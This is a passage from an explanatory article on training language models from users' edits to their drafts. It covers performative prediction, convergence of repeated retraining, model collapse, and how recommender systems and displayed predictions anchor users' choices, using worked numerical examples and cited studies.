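| Training | Summaries, thorough editor | Summaries, partial editor | Emails, thorough editor | Emails, partial editor |
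|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Imitation | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| Preference pairs | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Combined loss | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| Choice among the three | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.37 |

For summaries, imitation worked well when the training edits were thorough but barely worked when they were partial. The theory predicts this, because a partial edit leaves more of the old draft in the text the model copies. Preference training worked better than imitation when edits were partial, but was worse than no training when they were thorough. The combined loss was by far the best method for summaries, but it helped very little with emails when edits were partial.

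Some of these differences are fragile. The 0.93 for imitation has a standard deviation of 0.19 across three runs. When Misra and colleagues used a different language model as the test user, imitation on partial edits reduced the cost of summaries from 0.86 to 0.77, and preference training did no better, at 0.78. The combined loss still did better on summaries with the new test user.

The partial editor is the experiment's closest match to a user who tolerates some text she dislikes, but it is probably too easy to learn from. It picks at random which preferences to enforce, so it enforces each one in some of the records. A real employee may leave a closing line she dislikes in every email she sends, and then the log contains no correction of that line.

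The experiment also covers only one round. Every training draft came from the original Llama, and nobody trained a further model on edits to the new drafts. (Misra and colleagues do analyse repeated training mathematically.)

Misra and colleagues chose the training settings, such as the learning rate, that made 200 held-out edited texts most probable. These texts contain whatever the simulated user left in the drafts, so this check favours models that reproduce it. They acknowledge that the check may not predict performance in the test, and suggest this as a possible reason the combined loss did poorly on emails.

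### What translators' edits teach a translation model

Human edits show the same pull towards the draft. In *Post-edits Are Preferences Too*, Berger, Exel and colleagues (2024) trained a language model on machine translations from English that people had corrected, with 7,000 German examples from Wikipedia and 9,290 Russian ones from Microsoft Office. The machine translations came from other systems, so the researchers could check whether imitating the corrected versions made the model more likely to produce those systems' output.

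For both languages, training the model to imitate the corrected translations raised their probability, but it also raised the probability of the original machine translations, which were not in the training data. The corrected versions gained more for German, but the machine versions gained more for Russian, where the average gap in log-probability between the two fell from 0.161 to 0.133 on the test data. Berger and colleagues suggest that the two versions are so similar that training can't easily raise the probability of one without raising the other.

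The Russian result has at least two other possible causes. First, the model could barely translate into Russian before training, and often translated its instructions instead of the text, so learning the task at all would have made any reasonable Russian translation more probable. Second, people had left 56.7% of the Russian training examples unedited, compared with 6.4% of the German ones. Imitation trained the model on raw machine output in the unedited Russian examples, which would make the style of the system that produced it more probable in the edited ones too.

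Preference training had the opposite weakness. Berger and colleagues used a variant of DPO that aims for a fixed gap between the two texts, because the corrected translation always counts as the winner and ordinary DPO would keep widening the gap. With this method alone, the German model became less likely to produce the machine translations, but also slightly less likely to produce the corrected ones. The Russian model learned which of two translations to rank higher but still translated badly, scoring 73 out of 100 on an automatic quality measure, compared with 94 after imitation.

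The best results came from imitation first, then preference training with an added imitation term. This raised the Russian score to 95 and the gap in log-probability to 0.419. Imitation makes the edited text more probable, and the preference term keeps the original draft from becoming more probable too. This may explain why the combined loss did so well on summaries in Misra's experiment. Llama's summaries needed heavy editing, so preference pairs alone may have been as inadequate for them as for Russian.

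### Edits to a system that is no longer in use

Companies often replace a model before they have collected edits to its drafts. *StalePO* (Dhaipule, Kharbanda and colleagues, 2026) describes this situation at Amazon, where translators had corrected the output of older translation systems and the company wanted to train a newer model on those corrections. The newer model's translations were already better in most respects, but the corrections still contained useful information about style and fluency.

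To see how much of the old system's output remained in the corrections, the researchers compared 24,220 corrected segments of English-to-Hindi translation with the old system's output and with translations by the newer model, GPT-OSS 120B. They measured the edit rate, which is the number of word changes needed to turn one text into the other, divided by text length. It averaged 0.426 against the old output and 0.517 against the newer model's. The corrected version was closer to the old output in 55.3% of segments and closer to the new one in 23.7%, with the rest tied.

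Dhaipule and colleagues argue that if the translators had worked independently of the old output, the two rates should be about the same. But the rates could differ even then, because the old system might have worded its translations more like a Hindi translator would. The researchers also generated the newer model's translations with a setting that makes word choice more random, which could have made them less like any human version.

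The choice of data could also matter, because a classifier had kept only segments in which translators modernised the style or fixed the punctuation. Such changes may leave most of a sentence alone, which would make the corrections look closer to the old output than usual. But the filter also excluded untouched segments, which have an edit rate of zero, and that would have the opposite effect. An independent set of translations would settle the question by showing how far a translator's unaided text is from each system's output. Without one, the comparison shows that the corrections resemble the old system's output more, but not how much of the resemblance the old drafts caused. Some influence is very likely, since translators keep the parts of a draft they don't correct.

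The resemblance also affects how a company judges its models. Translation researchers often score a system by how closely its output matches a human reference. With the corrected texts as references, the model trained by imitation had the highest score by a wide margin on BLEU, a measure of shared word sequences, rising from 37.4 to 45.8. But when a language model judged each translation on seven aspects of quality, imitation increased the share that passed all seven by only 1.8 percentage points. StalePO, the paper's own method, increased it by 14.9 points, even though its BLEU score fell to 36.4.

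One reason is that Amazon asks for everyday words in its style guide, such as the English "enter" written in Hindi script, while formal Hindi words often remain in the corrected texts. A company that relied on those texts as references would have chosen the worse model.

### Learning from an edit without copying it

StalePO uses the corrections as evidence of what was wrong with the old output, and not as texts to imitate. Training minimises

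$$\sigma(r_w) - \sigma(r_w - r_l) + \lambda \max\left(0,\ \log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_b \mid x)}{\pi(y_b \mid x)}\right).$$

Here $r_w$ and $r_l$ measure how much training has raised the probability of the corrected text and the old system's output, respectively. The first term discourages the model from making the corrected text more probable. The second rewards it for lowering the old output's probability further, so that the corrected text still ranks higher. The last term adds a penalty if $y_b$, a translation that the newer model produced before training, becomes less probable.

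The scores $r_w$ and $r_l$ also include a comparison between the model and its frozen copy at every token, covering all the words that could come next, not just the one in the text. Dhaipule and colleagues added it because a sentence's total probability doesn't show where in the sentence the model has changed. Without it, training could fix one word while making the model's other choices less varied.

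The researchers tested these parts separately and in combination on the Hindi data. The downward pressure, the anchor and the token comparison each left the pass rate within one percentage point of the untrained model's when used alone, as did ordinary DPO. The downward pressure and the anchor together raised the pass rate by 7.4 points, and all three parts raised it by 14.9. Two of the parts produced about half of the gain, although Dhaipule and colleagues call all three jointly necessary.

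Professional translators confirmed the improvement on 2,000 of the Hindi segments, where the share that passed every check rose by 13.8 points. Most of the gain was in style and fluency. Accuracy fell by 5.4 points in the language model's ratings and 3.5 in the translators' ratings, mainly because the trained model left some short passages untranslated. For Turkish, where the researchers hadn't filtered the corrections for style, the overall gain was 4.6 points, and no human judges checked it.

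The method works for Amazon because the corrected drafts came from an older and mostly worse system. In the closing-line example, the drafts come from the same model the company is about to train. The anchor text $y_b$ would then be another of that model's drafts, and it would almost certainly end with "Please don't hesitate to reach out with any questions." The preference terms would make the line less probable because 30 employees deleted it, while the anchor would penalise the model for dropping it. Dhaipule and colleagues recommend imitation when the edited texts are better than the model's own in every respect. But imitation produced the 70% rate in this example, and the next 100 employees will start with drafts from a model that has learned that rate.

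## What happens when the model is retrained again and again

After one round of imitation, the model writes the closing line in 70% of its drafts. Another 100 employees with the same mix of views (20 want the line, 30 delete it and 50 leave the ending alone) now edit those drafts. The numbers are still invented and illustrate only the mechanism, not the size of the effect.

If $p$ is the share of drafts with the line, then the share of sent emails with the line is $0.2 + 0.5p$. Imitation makes this the next model's share:

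$$p_{\text{next}} = 0.2 + 0.5p.$$

The share starts at 1, falls to 0.70, 0.55, 0.475 and 0.4375, and settles at 0.40. That is twice the 20% of emails that would have the line if people wrote without drafts.

The share settles at 40% because 20 of the 50 employees who have an opinion about the line want it. The indifferent employees leave each draft as it is, so they affect how long the share takes to settle but not where it settles. If only one employee in 100 wanted the line, one disliked it and 98 were indifferent, the share would settle at 50%, although only 1% would write the line unaided. Starting from 100%, it would take about 34 rounds of retraining to fall halfway, to 75%, so the phrases that few people care about last longest.

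### Stable points and optima

Performative prediction is the theory of models whose deployment changes the data they are later trained and judged on. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a bank that charges a high interest rate because it predicts a high risk of default. The high rate then makes default more likely.

They describe such effects with a map, $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$, from a model with parameters $\theta$ to the data that people produce once the model is in use. For the closing line, $\theta$ is just $p$, and $\mathcal{D}(p)$ is a collection of emails of which a share $0.2 + 0.5p$ have the line. Retraining, which Perdomo and colleagues call repeated risk minimisation, picks the model with the lowest average loss $\ell$ on the data that the previous model gave rise to:

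$$\theta_{t+1} = \arg\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{Z \sim \mathcal{D}(\theta_t)}\, \ell(Z;\theta).$$

A stable point is a model that doesn't change when it is retrained on the data its deployment produces. A performative optimum is a model with the lowest performative risk, which is a model's expected loss on the data its own deployment produces, $\mathbb{E}_{Z \sim \mathcal{D}(\theta)}\, \ell(Z;\theta)$. A developer can check whether her deployed model is a stable point by comparing it with other models on the data she already has. To find the optimum, she would need to know what data every other model would produce, and nobody has deployed those models.

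The closing line shows how the two can differ. Let $Y$ be 1 if an email has the line and 0 if it doesn't, and let the loss be $(Y-p)^2$. For any batch of emails, the best $p$ is the share that have the line, so retraining follows the same sequence as before and the stable point is 0.40. The performative risk is

$$(0.2+0.5p)(1-p)^2 + (0.8-0.5p)\,p^2 = 0.2 + 0.1p,$$

which is lowest at $p = 0$. With these numbers, the risk also happens to equal the share of emails that employees edit, since $0.3p$ of them lose the line and $0.2(1-p)$ gain it. Employees edit 30% of emails at the start, 24% at the stable point and 20% at the optimum. But a developer at the stable point sees no reason to change anything, because the line is in 40% of the drafts and 40% of the sent emails. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction: Past and Future*, compare stable points to echo chambers, where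 "what we hear doesn't challenge our beliefs".

A performative optimum isn't necessarily more accurate or better for users. Perdomo and colleagues illustrate this with a biased coin whose chance of heads moves towards the prediction. For example, the coin might land heads 70% of the time if the model predicts 50%, with each extra percentage point in the prediction adding 0.2 points to the chance of heads. The stable prediction is then 75%, which matches how often the coin lands heads. The performative optimum is to predict 83%, although the coin then lands heads only 77% of the time. This gives a lower average squared error than the stable prediction because the exaggerated prediction makes the coin more lopsided and therefore easier to predict. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call this steering, as opposed to learning, which means fitting the data as they are.

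### When retraining settles

Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a single stable point if the data are not too sensitive to the model. Their condition involves three numbers:

- The sensitivity, $\varepsilon$, limits how far the data move when the model changes by one unit. They measure this with the earth mover's distance, which counts how much probability has to move and how far.
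- The curvature, $\gamma$, is a lower limit on how sharply the loss bends upwards around the best model.
- The smoothness, $L$, limits how much the slope of the loss changes when the data or the model change by one unit.

If the model changes by one unit, the data move by at most $\varepsilon$, so the slope of the loss changes by at most $\varepsilon L$. The best model for the new data is then at most $\varepsilon L/\gamma$ units from the best model for the old data. If this is less than one, every retraining changes the model less than the one before, and the process converges. The condition is therefore

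$$\varepsilon < \frac{\gamma}{L}.$$

For the closing line, $\gamma$ and $L$ are both 2, so $\varepsilon$ has to be below 1. Adding the line to another 10% of drafts adds it to another 5% of emails, so $\varepsilon$ is 0.5 and the distance to the stable point halves each round.

Perdomo and colleagues also prove a limit on the distance between stable points and optima. In the example, the limit is 0.5 and the actual distance is 0.40. A limit of 0.5 is a weak guarantee for a share that must lie between 0 and 1. *The Limitations of Model Retraining in the Face of Performativity* (Kabra and Patel, 2024) shows that the stable point can also have a much higher loss than the optimum. In the paper's simplest case, the model shifts both the average outcome and its spread. If each shifts by half a unit when the model changes by one unit, the loss at the stable point is twice the loss at the optimum.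 If only the average shifts, the two points are the same.

Retraining can also alternate between two models forever. Perdomo and colleagues give a case where the outcome is always 0 if the model predicts at least one half, and always 1 otherwise. Each new model fits the last outcome perfectly and causes the opposite one.

Repeated preference training can swing in a similar way. Suppose the developer uses DPO in every round, with the previous model as the frozen copy, and trains until the formula reaches its best value. In each round, a share $0.3p$ of the emails yield a pair in which the version without the line wins, and $0.2(1-p)$ yield a pair in which the version with the line wins. Training then changes the log-odds of the line by

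$$\frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{0.2(1-p)}{0.3p}.$$

This is zero at $p = 0.40$, so preference training has the same stable point as imitation. Whether the model gets there depends on $\beta$, the setting that keeps it close to the frozen copy. With $\beta = 2$, a model that starts at 99% goes to 89%, then 70%, then 55%, and eventually reaches 40%. With $\beta = 1$, it gets to 40% in one step. With $\beta = 0.5$, it overshoots and alternates between 99% and 0.4%. Smaller values make the swings larger, though stopping training early would dampen them.

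*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) applies performative prediction to the repeated training of reward models and also finds that steady convergence is not guaranteed, because the theorem's conditions may not hold. *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (2026) reports that repeated fine-tuning rarely strengthens a model's traits, but describes repeated preference optimisation as a plausible way for a trait to keep growing if users consistently favour it, as they may with flattery or warmth.

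So far, the model has chosen its ending at random, in the proportions it learned. A model that always writes its most likely version would instead put the line in every draft after the first round, because the line then has a probability of 70%. The next 100 employees would again send it in 70% of their emails, and so would every later group. If the first model had always left the line out, only 20% of the emails would have had it, and every later model would have left it out too. The same employees can therefore sustain either habit, depending on what the first model wrote.

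*Data Feedback Loops* (2022) explains that a model that samples its outputs roughly preserves the proportions in its training data, which limits how much a bias can grow from round to round. A model that always picks the top prediction may not preserve those proportions. In the one-round experiment by Misra and colleagues, Llama wrote the training drafts by always picking the most likely next token.

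Real companies also have a limited number of emails. Kabra and Patel prove that a model retrained on the same number of samples each round never fully settles. With 1,000 emails per round, the share of drafts with the closing line would keep wandering by about two percentage points around 40%. They show that the developer can remove this error by collecting more data in each round than in the last, or by penalising changes from the previous model more heavily each round.

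### Separating the users' signal from the model's influence

Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, studies where retraining leads when the model's influence is large. He assumes that the average outcome has two parts,

$$\mathbb{E}[Y] = s + b f,$$

where $f$ is the current model's prediction, $b$ is the strength of its influence, and $s$ is a stable signal that doesn't depend on the model. For a video platform, $Y$ could be the time people spend watching a video, $s$ the part that comes from its quality, and $bf$ the part that comes from the platform showing it more prominently.

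Hardt adds a penalty, $\delta f^2$, which pulls predictions towards zero. If the average outcome is $m$, the developer minimises $(f-m)^2 + \delta f^2$. Setting the slope, $2(f-m) + 2\delta f$, to zero gives $f = m/(1+\delta)$, so the update is

$$f_{t+1} = \frac{s + b f_t}{1+\delta}.$$

The fixed point is the value that this update leaves unchanged:

$$f = \frac{s}{1+\delta-b}.$$

Each round of retraining multiplies the distance from the fixed point by $b/(1+\delta)$, where $b$ is the model's influence and $\delta$ is the penalty. A large enough penalty therefore makes retraining converge however strong the influence is. Without the penalty, retraining converges only if $|b| < 1$.

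The model ends up with the stable signal multiplied by a constant. Hardt describes this as convergence to the signal's direction, which preserves the ranking but not the absolute numbers. For example, if people would write one closing line in 20% of emails and another in 10%, and $b$ is 0.5 for both, the drafts settle at 40% and 20%, so the first line is still twice as common as the second.

But the ranking is guaranteed to hold only if people tolerate the two lines equally. Suppose people would write a third line in only 5% of emails, but so few bother to delete it that $b$ is 0.9. Without a penalty, it settles at $0.05/0.1$, or 50%, and overtakes the other two. Hardt's analysis allows influence to vary in this way, and he notes that the result then may not point in the signal's direction. Tolerance probably varies a lot between phrases, so the ranking result is less reassuring for edited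 drafts than it first seems.

In the original example, $s$ is 0.20 and $b$ is 0.5. The developer knows neither, but Hardt shows that two retraining steps are enough to calculate both. Subtracting one update from the next removes $s$. With no penalty, this gives

$$b = \frac{f_{t+2}-f_{t+1}}{f_{t+1}-f_t} = \frac{0.55-0.70}{0.70-1} = \frac{0.15}{0.30} = 0.5,$$

$$s = f_{t+1} - b f_t = 0.70 - 0.50 = 0.20.$$

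The developer has recovered the unaided rate from the draft rates of three consecutive models, without collecting any unaided emails or waiting for retraining to converge.

Strictly, the result is the share of emails that would have the line if no draft included it. This equals the unaided rate here because the example assumes that everyone who wants the line adds it. Real employees who want the line might not add it when the draft leaves it out, and the estimate would then be too low. The method also needs large changes between models. By the fifth retraining, the share falls by less than two percentage points from one model to the next, which would be hard to distinguish from chance in a sample of 1,000 emails.

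The developer could also try to reach the unaided rate directly by setting the penalty equal to the influence. With $\delta = 0.5$, the share of drafts with the line would fall from 100% to 47%, 29% and 23%, and settle at 20%. But if she counted emails without the line instead, the same penalty would push their share down to 30%, leaving the line in 70% of drafts. The penalty pulls whichever share she counts towards zero, so what happens to the 50 indifferent employees depends on which share she counts.

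### The target that editing sustains

Misra and colleagues call their equation linking edits to an ideal assistant, $\pi_\star$, the balance equation. With the example's rates of adding and deleting the line, it becomes

$$\frac{\pi_\star(\text{line})}{\pi_\star(\text{no line})} = \frac{0.2}{0.3}.$$

The equation holds if the ideal assistant writes the line 40% of the time, which is the stable point again.

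From the balance equation and one further assumption, Misra and colleagues derive a contraction lemma. If $\pi$ is the model that writes the drafts and $q \circ \pi$ is the resulting distribution of edited texts, then

$$\lVert q \circ \pi - \pi_\star \rVert \le (1-\gamma_{\min})\, \lVert \pi - \pi_\star \rVert.$$

The distance here is total variation, which for two endings is the difference in how often the line appears. The lemma also assumes that, whatever the draft, the user ends up with the ideal assistant's most probable text with probability at least $\gamma_{\min}$. In the example, that text is the email without the line, and the lowest probability of ending up with it is 30%, when the draft includes the line. The lemma therefore guarantees that editing removes at least 30% of the distance to the target, and in this example it removes half.

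The proof first shows that editing leaves the target unchanged. If 40% of drafts have the line, employees delete it from 12% of all emails and add it to another 12%, so the edits cancel out. The proof then uses the fact that a share $\gamma_{\min}$ of the probability goes to the same text whatever the draft, so only the rest can carry differences between drafts forward. This second step doesn't involve what users want, and the balance equation only determines where the process ends. Data can contradict that equation only when there are three or more possible endings, because with two, some target always satisfies it.

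Imitation makes the next model match $q \circ \pi$, so repeated imitation converges to $\pi_\star$. In the example, however, $\pi_\star$ is the rate that editing sustains, not the rate at which people would write the line on their own. This problem can't arise in the case that Misra and colleagues use to show that their assumptions can hold, because the draft there doesn't affect how likely the user is to end up with any given text.

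### When preferences move

The calculations so far also assume that people's preferences stay the same. Now suppose the same employees keep using the assistant, and in each round, 10% of the indifferent ones who see the line come to want it. In the first round, every draft has the line, so all 50 indifferent employees see it and five come to want it. That leaves 25 who want the line and 45 who are indifferent. After the second retraining, the share of drafts with the line is $0.25 + 0.45 \times 0.70 = 0.565$, compared with 0.55 if preferences had stayed the same.

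The table shows the share of drafts with the line in three versions of the example.

| Number of retrainings | Fixed preferences, model samples its ending | Fixed preferences, model always writes the likeliest ending | Changing preferences, model samples its ending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 1 | 70% | 100% | 70% |
| 2 | 55% | 100% | 56.5% |
| 3 | 47.5% | 100% | 51.8% |
| 4 | 43.8% | 100% | 51.0% |
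| 10 | 40.1% | 100% | 57.6% |
| In the long run | 40% | 100% | 70% |

With changing preferences, the share of drafts with the line falls for four rounds and then climbs towards 70%, as all the indifferent employees gradually come to want it. In the end, 70 employees want the line and would write it unaided, and the model includes it in 70% of drafts. A developer who then compared the model's drafts with unaided emails would find the line equally often in both.

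The shift doesn't save the employees any work. They edit 42% of emails at the end, up from 30% at the start, because the model can't distinguish employees who want the line from those who don't. Preferences can therefore change a lot even when the change doesn't make the system work any better.

The two-step calculation now gives an influence of $0.135/0.30 = 0.45$ and an unaided rate of $0.70 - 0.45 = 0.25$, instead of the original 0.20. The 0.25 is the share of employees who want the line after the first drafts have changed some minds. Repeating the calculation on later models gives 0.32, 0.42 and 0.93. With fixed preferences, every set of three consecutive models gives the same answer (apart from sampling error), so the developer could at least tell from this disagreement that something has changed, though not what. Wishes can also change for reasons unrelated to the assistant, and *Partially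 Performative Prediction* (2026) studies this situation, in which the stable points and optima can drift.

The example violates the assumption, stated explicitly by Perdomo and colleagues, that the map $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$ stays fixed, so that deploying the same model at two different times produces the same data. When 70% of drafts have the line, 55% of emails have it under the original preferences, 56.5% after one round of change and 70% in the end. Hardt also analyses signals and influences that change over time. He shows that retraining still converges if both eventually settle, but that the two-step estimate no longer isolates the influence without further assumptions.

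*Performative Prediction in a Stateful World* (Brown, Hod and Kalemaj, 2020) lets the new data depend on the previous data as well as on the model. It replaces the stable point with a stable pair: a model and a state of the population that leave each other unchanged. Convergence is then harder to guarantee. In one example, the outcome depends equally on the previous outcome and the current model, and retraining converges only if the sensitivity is below one half, compared with a limit of one for the same loss in the original theory.

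Brown and colleagues also consider waiting to retrain until people have fully adapted to the current model. This makes convergence easier to prove, but it would be a bad idea for the closing line. The first model would stay in use until all 50 indifferent employees had come to want the line. The next model would then write it in 70% of drafts. The developer would reach a stable pair in one retraining, but her own product would have produced those employees' preferences.

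*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) analyses a system in which the model and its users change together. In each round, the model offers several outputs and a user picks one. She is more likely to pick an output that suits her current preferences. The developer trains the next model on the picks, and users' preferences then move a little towards the new model's average output.

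If the developer trains only on these picks, an output with a large enough initial lead eventually becomes the only one the model produces, and users come to prefer it. Many outputs could end up as the only one, so the outcome depends on where the system starts. The earlier paper *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (2024) assumed fixed preferences and also found that variety disappears, but under that assumption the model moves towards the outputs people liked best from the beginning.

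Wei and colleagues support their mathematics with experiments on image and text models that use simulated preferences. Their users can only choose among the model's outputs, but an employee can type a line that no draft contained. This makes complete lock-in less likely with edits than with choices. In the closing-line example, the share can't stay at 0% or 100% as long as the model samples its ending, because some employees always add the line and others always delete it.

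### How much fresh human text helps

Wei and colleagues find that the outcome stops depending on the starting point if the developer mixes in enough reference data from a fixed outside source. Researchers have studied this remedy mainly in connection with model collapse, in which models trained repeatedly on their own output lose variety and eventually quality. *RAG Collapse* (2026) explains the loss of variety with a die. If ten rolls include no 2 and someone reweights the die to match those rolls, it will never show a 2 again. Similarly, a model that learns from a limited sample of its own text can permanently lose rare phrases.

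*Technohybridism* (2026) points out that this research concerns a closed technical loop, whereas in society, people or institutions choose which machine-written text persists. Editing adds a further protection, because people can restore what the model has lost. If the closing line vanished from the drafts, the 20 employees who want it would type it back in. But a phrase that people would gladly keep, yet nobody would think to add, could still disappear for good.

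Hardt's results suggest that a little fresh human text in each round is enough to bring the model closer to the human distribution. If a fraction $\phi$ of each training set is fresh and the rest comes from the latest model, each round multiplies the distance between the model and the human distribution by $1-\phi$. The fraction can shrink over time and the distance will still approach zero, provided that the sum of the fractions over all rounds grows without limit.

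Keeping old data makes this much slower. If 10% of each new batch is fresh text and the developer discards earlier data, the distance halves in about seven rounds. If she keeps everything, the distance shrinks roughly in proportion to $t^{-0.1}$ after $t$ rounds, so halving it takes about a thousand times as many rounds as have already passed. According to *Technohybridism*, Gerstgrasser and colleagues found in 2024 that keeping real data while adding synthetic data can prevent collapse. Keeping old data may also preserve the first model's quirks for a very long time.

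*Preventing Model Collapse* (2026) is less optimistic. It says that small, fixed proportions of real data are not enough to stop collapse, and that developers need more human text than earlier work implied. The difference probably comes from sampling error, since Hardt assumes unlimited data and a model that fits them perfectly. If a phrase belongs in 20% of texts and a developer trains on 1,000 texts per round, 1% of them fresh, random errors build up until the model's rate of using the phrase is typically about nine percentage points off. With 10% fresh text, it is about three points off.

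Even with unlimited data, fresh text helps less when the rest of the training set consists of edited drafts. If a fraction $\phi$ of the emails in the closing-line example are unaided, the update becomes

$$p_{\text{next}} = 0.2\phi + (1-\phi)(0.2 + 0.5p),$$

and the share settles at $0.4/(1+\phi)$. With 10% unaided emails, that is 36%, and with half unaided emails, it is still 27%. A model that otherwise learned only from its own unedited text would eventually reach the true 20% with any fixed fraction of fresh emails, because nothing would pull it elsewhere. Edited drafts have their own pull, towards 40%, and the fresh emails have to compete with it.

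The source of the fresh text also matters. Wei and colleagues use fixed reference data, which can keep the system from changing as users' preferences change. Unaided emails from current users can't do this because they reflect the new preferences. In the version of the example where preferences change, 43 of the 100 employees want the line after ten retrainings. If the developer then asked all of them to write without drafts, 43% of their emails would include the line, more than twice the original rate.

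## What recommender systems show about learning from influenced choices

Recommender systems, which pick the films, products or news that each user sees, had this problem long before writing assistants did. A user mostly chooses from what the system shows her, and the system trains on her choices to decide what to show next. In *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017) call the result algorithmic confounding, meaning that the records of users' choices reflect both what they like and what the system showed them.

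Suppose a video site has two films, and 60% of viewers would enjoy the first and 70% would enjoy the second. The site shows each film to ten people. Six enjoy the first, but by chance only five enjoy the second. If the site then recommends only the film with the better record, everyone sees the first film, and its record will probably stay near 60%. The second film's record stays at five out of ten because nobody else sees it. This is an exposure effect, and it can happen even if nobody's taste or judgement changes.

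A site can also influence the feedback itself. If it tells a viewer that she will probably give a film 4.5 stars, she may rate it higher than she otherwise would, an effect called anchoring. If it keeps recommending thrillers, she may come to like thrillers more. In all these cases, the site's records show a user who likes what the site recommended.

### How repeated training narrows what people choose

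Chaney and colleagues studied exposure by simulating 100 users whose tastes never change. Ten new items arrive at each time step, and each user picks one item they have not picked before. Users know in advance about 98% of how much they would enjoy an item, but they also favour items near the top of the list. The simulation multiplies a user's expected enjoyment of the item in position $n$ by $n^{-0.8}$, so a user picks the tenth item over the first only if they expect to enjoy it more than six times as much.

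In one version, each recommender trained once, on 50 steps in which users chose among new items shown in random order, and then ran for 50 more steps. In the other, it trained after 10 such steps and retrained at each of the remaining 90. The researchers paired each user with the user the system considered most similar, and divided the number of items both had chosen by the number at least one had chosen. They compared this overlap with the overlap under an ideal ranking, based on what each user would really enjoy.

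When the recommender systems were trained only once, users' choices became slightly more similar than under the ideal ranking, then returned to that level. With repeated training, every method except random ordering made choices more similar than the ideal ranking did, and this excess kept growing without a matching gain in enjoyment. Users who lost the most enjoyment generally also had the most excess similarity to other users. Retraining may not explain the whole difference, because the repeatedly trained systems also started with a fifth as much data collected before recommendations began.

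Chaney and colleagues also warn about testing a new recommender on records from an old one. People could only choose what the old system made visible, so the test favours new systems that resemble it. Similarly, using Amazon's corrected translations as references favoured the model that had imitated them. In a preliminary test, Chaney and colleagues found that reweighting the records could both increase enjoyment and reduce the excess similarity.

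### How a displayed rating pulls the user's own

The closest earlier parallel to an edit influenced by a system's draft is a rating that a user gives after seeing the system's prediction of it. In *Is seeing believing?* (2003), Cosley and colleagues tested whether such predictions influence ratings. They asked users of the film site MovieLens to re-rate films and showed some of them a "prediction" that was actually their old rating moved up or down by one point. People tended to move their new ratings in the same direction, although they could tell when a system was manipulating its predictions. According to Sami's lecture slides, *Explanations and Interface Variations* (2009), about 60% of repeated ratings matched the original, and more did when the displayed prediction was accurate.

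These users had to remember films they had seen some time ago, and a vague memory may be easy to influence. In *Recommender Systems, Consumer Preferences, and Anchoring Effects*, Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues (2011) avoided this problem by having people watch something new and rate it straight away. In their first study, 206 people watched the same episode of a little-known comedy. Most also saw a made-up prediction of their own rating, either 1.5 or 4.5 out of 5.

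| What people saw | Average rating after a prediction of 1.5 | Average rating after a prediction of 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction before the episode | 2.78 | 3.48 |
| Prediction after the episode | 2.88 | 3.43 |
| Prediction before the episode, from a system "in its early stages of development" | 2.83 | 3.08 |

People who saw no prediction gave the episode 3.22 on average. Among those who saw the prediction before watching, ratings differed between high and low predictions by $d = 0.71$, a medium to large effect. The timing of the prediction made no detectable difference. This suggests that the prediction influenced people as they chose a rating and did not change how much they enjoyed the episode.

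When the researchers described the system as unfinished, the difference between the effects of high and low predictions was no longer statistically significant. People seem to have treated the prediction partly as information and given it less weight when they had less reason to trust it. If drafts work the same way, people will defer to them more as assistants improve.

In the second study, the system predicted 197 people's ratings from their ratings of other programmes. It showed some people its true prediction, showed others a figure 1.5 points too high or too low, and showed the rest nothing. On average, people shown raised figures gave ratings 0.40 points above the true prediction, and those shown lowered figures gave ratings 0.12 points below it ($d = 0.53$). Seeing the true prediction had no detectable effect. Ratings exceeded it by 0.13 points when people saw it and by 0.14 when they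 didn't.

The raised and lowered predictions were 3 points apart, and the resulting ratings were 0.52 points apart, so about 17% of an error in the prediction passed into the user's rating. In a third study, 61 people rated jokes after seeing predictions altered by various amounts. The later journal article, *Do Recommender Systems Manipulate Consumer Preferences?* (2013), describes the effect as linear, which supports using a single percentage.

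That percentage makes it possible to work out what happens when the system trains on such ratings. If $u$ is the rating a user would give without a prediction and $f$ is the prediction she sees, her rating is roughly

$$r = u + 0.17\,(f - u).$$

Suppose a user would have given a film 3 stars but sees a prediction of 4.5 and gives it about 3.26. If the system learned from that rating and asked her again, showing 3.26 as its prediction, she would answer 3.04. The error would almost disappear in two rounds because she has her own opinion to return to, unlike the employees who were indifferent to the closing line. But people usually rate a film only once, so the 3.26 stays in the data and affects the predictions for other users.

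Anchoring also makes the system look more accurate than it is. The altered predictions in the second study were wrong by 1.5 points, but people's ratings differed from them by only about 1.24 points on average. A developer who used those ratings to check the predictions would underestimate the error by about a sixth. Edit cost also understates a draft's errors, because users make fewer changes to a draft that has influenced them.

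In the extreme case, a model's measured error can shrink towards zero because its own predictions have become the data. *A Mathematical Model of the Hidden Feedback Loop Effect in Machine Learning Systems* (Veprikov, Afanasyev and Khritankov, 2024) describes a model that predicts house prices and later trains on sales made at the prices it suggested. The paper associates this kind of loop with predictions that many people use and follow closely.

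Each of these experiments measured a rating given soon after the person saw a number, so none shows that anyone's taste changed. An abstract from ERIM's *Understanding the Effects of Recommender Systems on Consumer Views and Behaviors*, which summarises a later series of studies, reports that displayed recommendations also shifted how much people would pay for an item. The effect therefore extends beyond star ratings, but a person can offer more for a song without liking it more a week later.

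### Whether exposure changes taste

Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019), in *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, work out what would happen if exposure did change taste. A user's interest in an item is a number $\mu$, and she clicks on the item with probability $\sigma(\mu)$, where $\sigma$ is the function from the Bradley–Terry formula. Each time the system shows her the item, her interest changes by

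$$\mu_{t+1} - \mu_t = \begin{cases} +\delta & \text{if she clicks,} \\ -\delta & \text{if she does not.} \end{cases}$$

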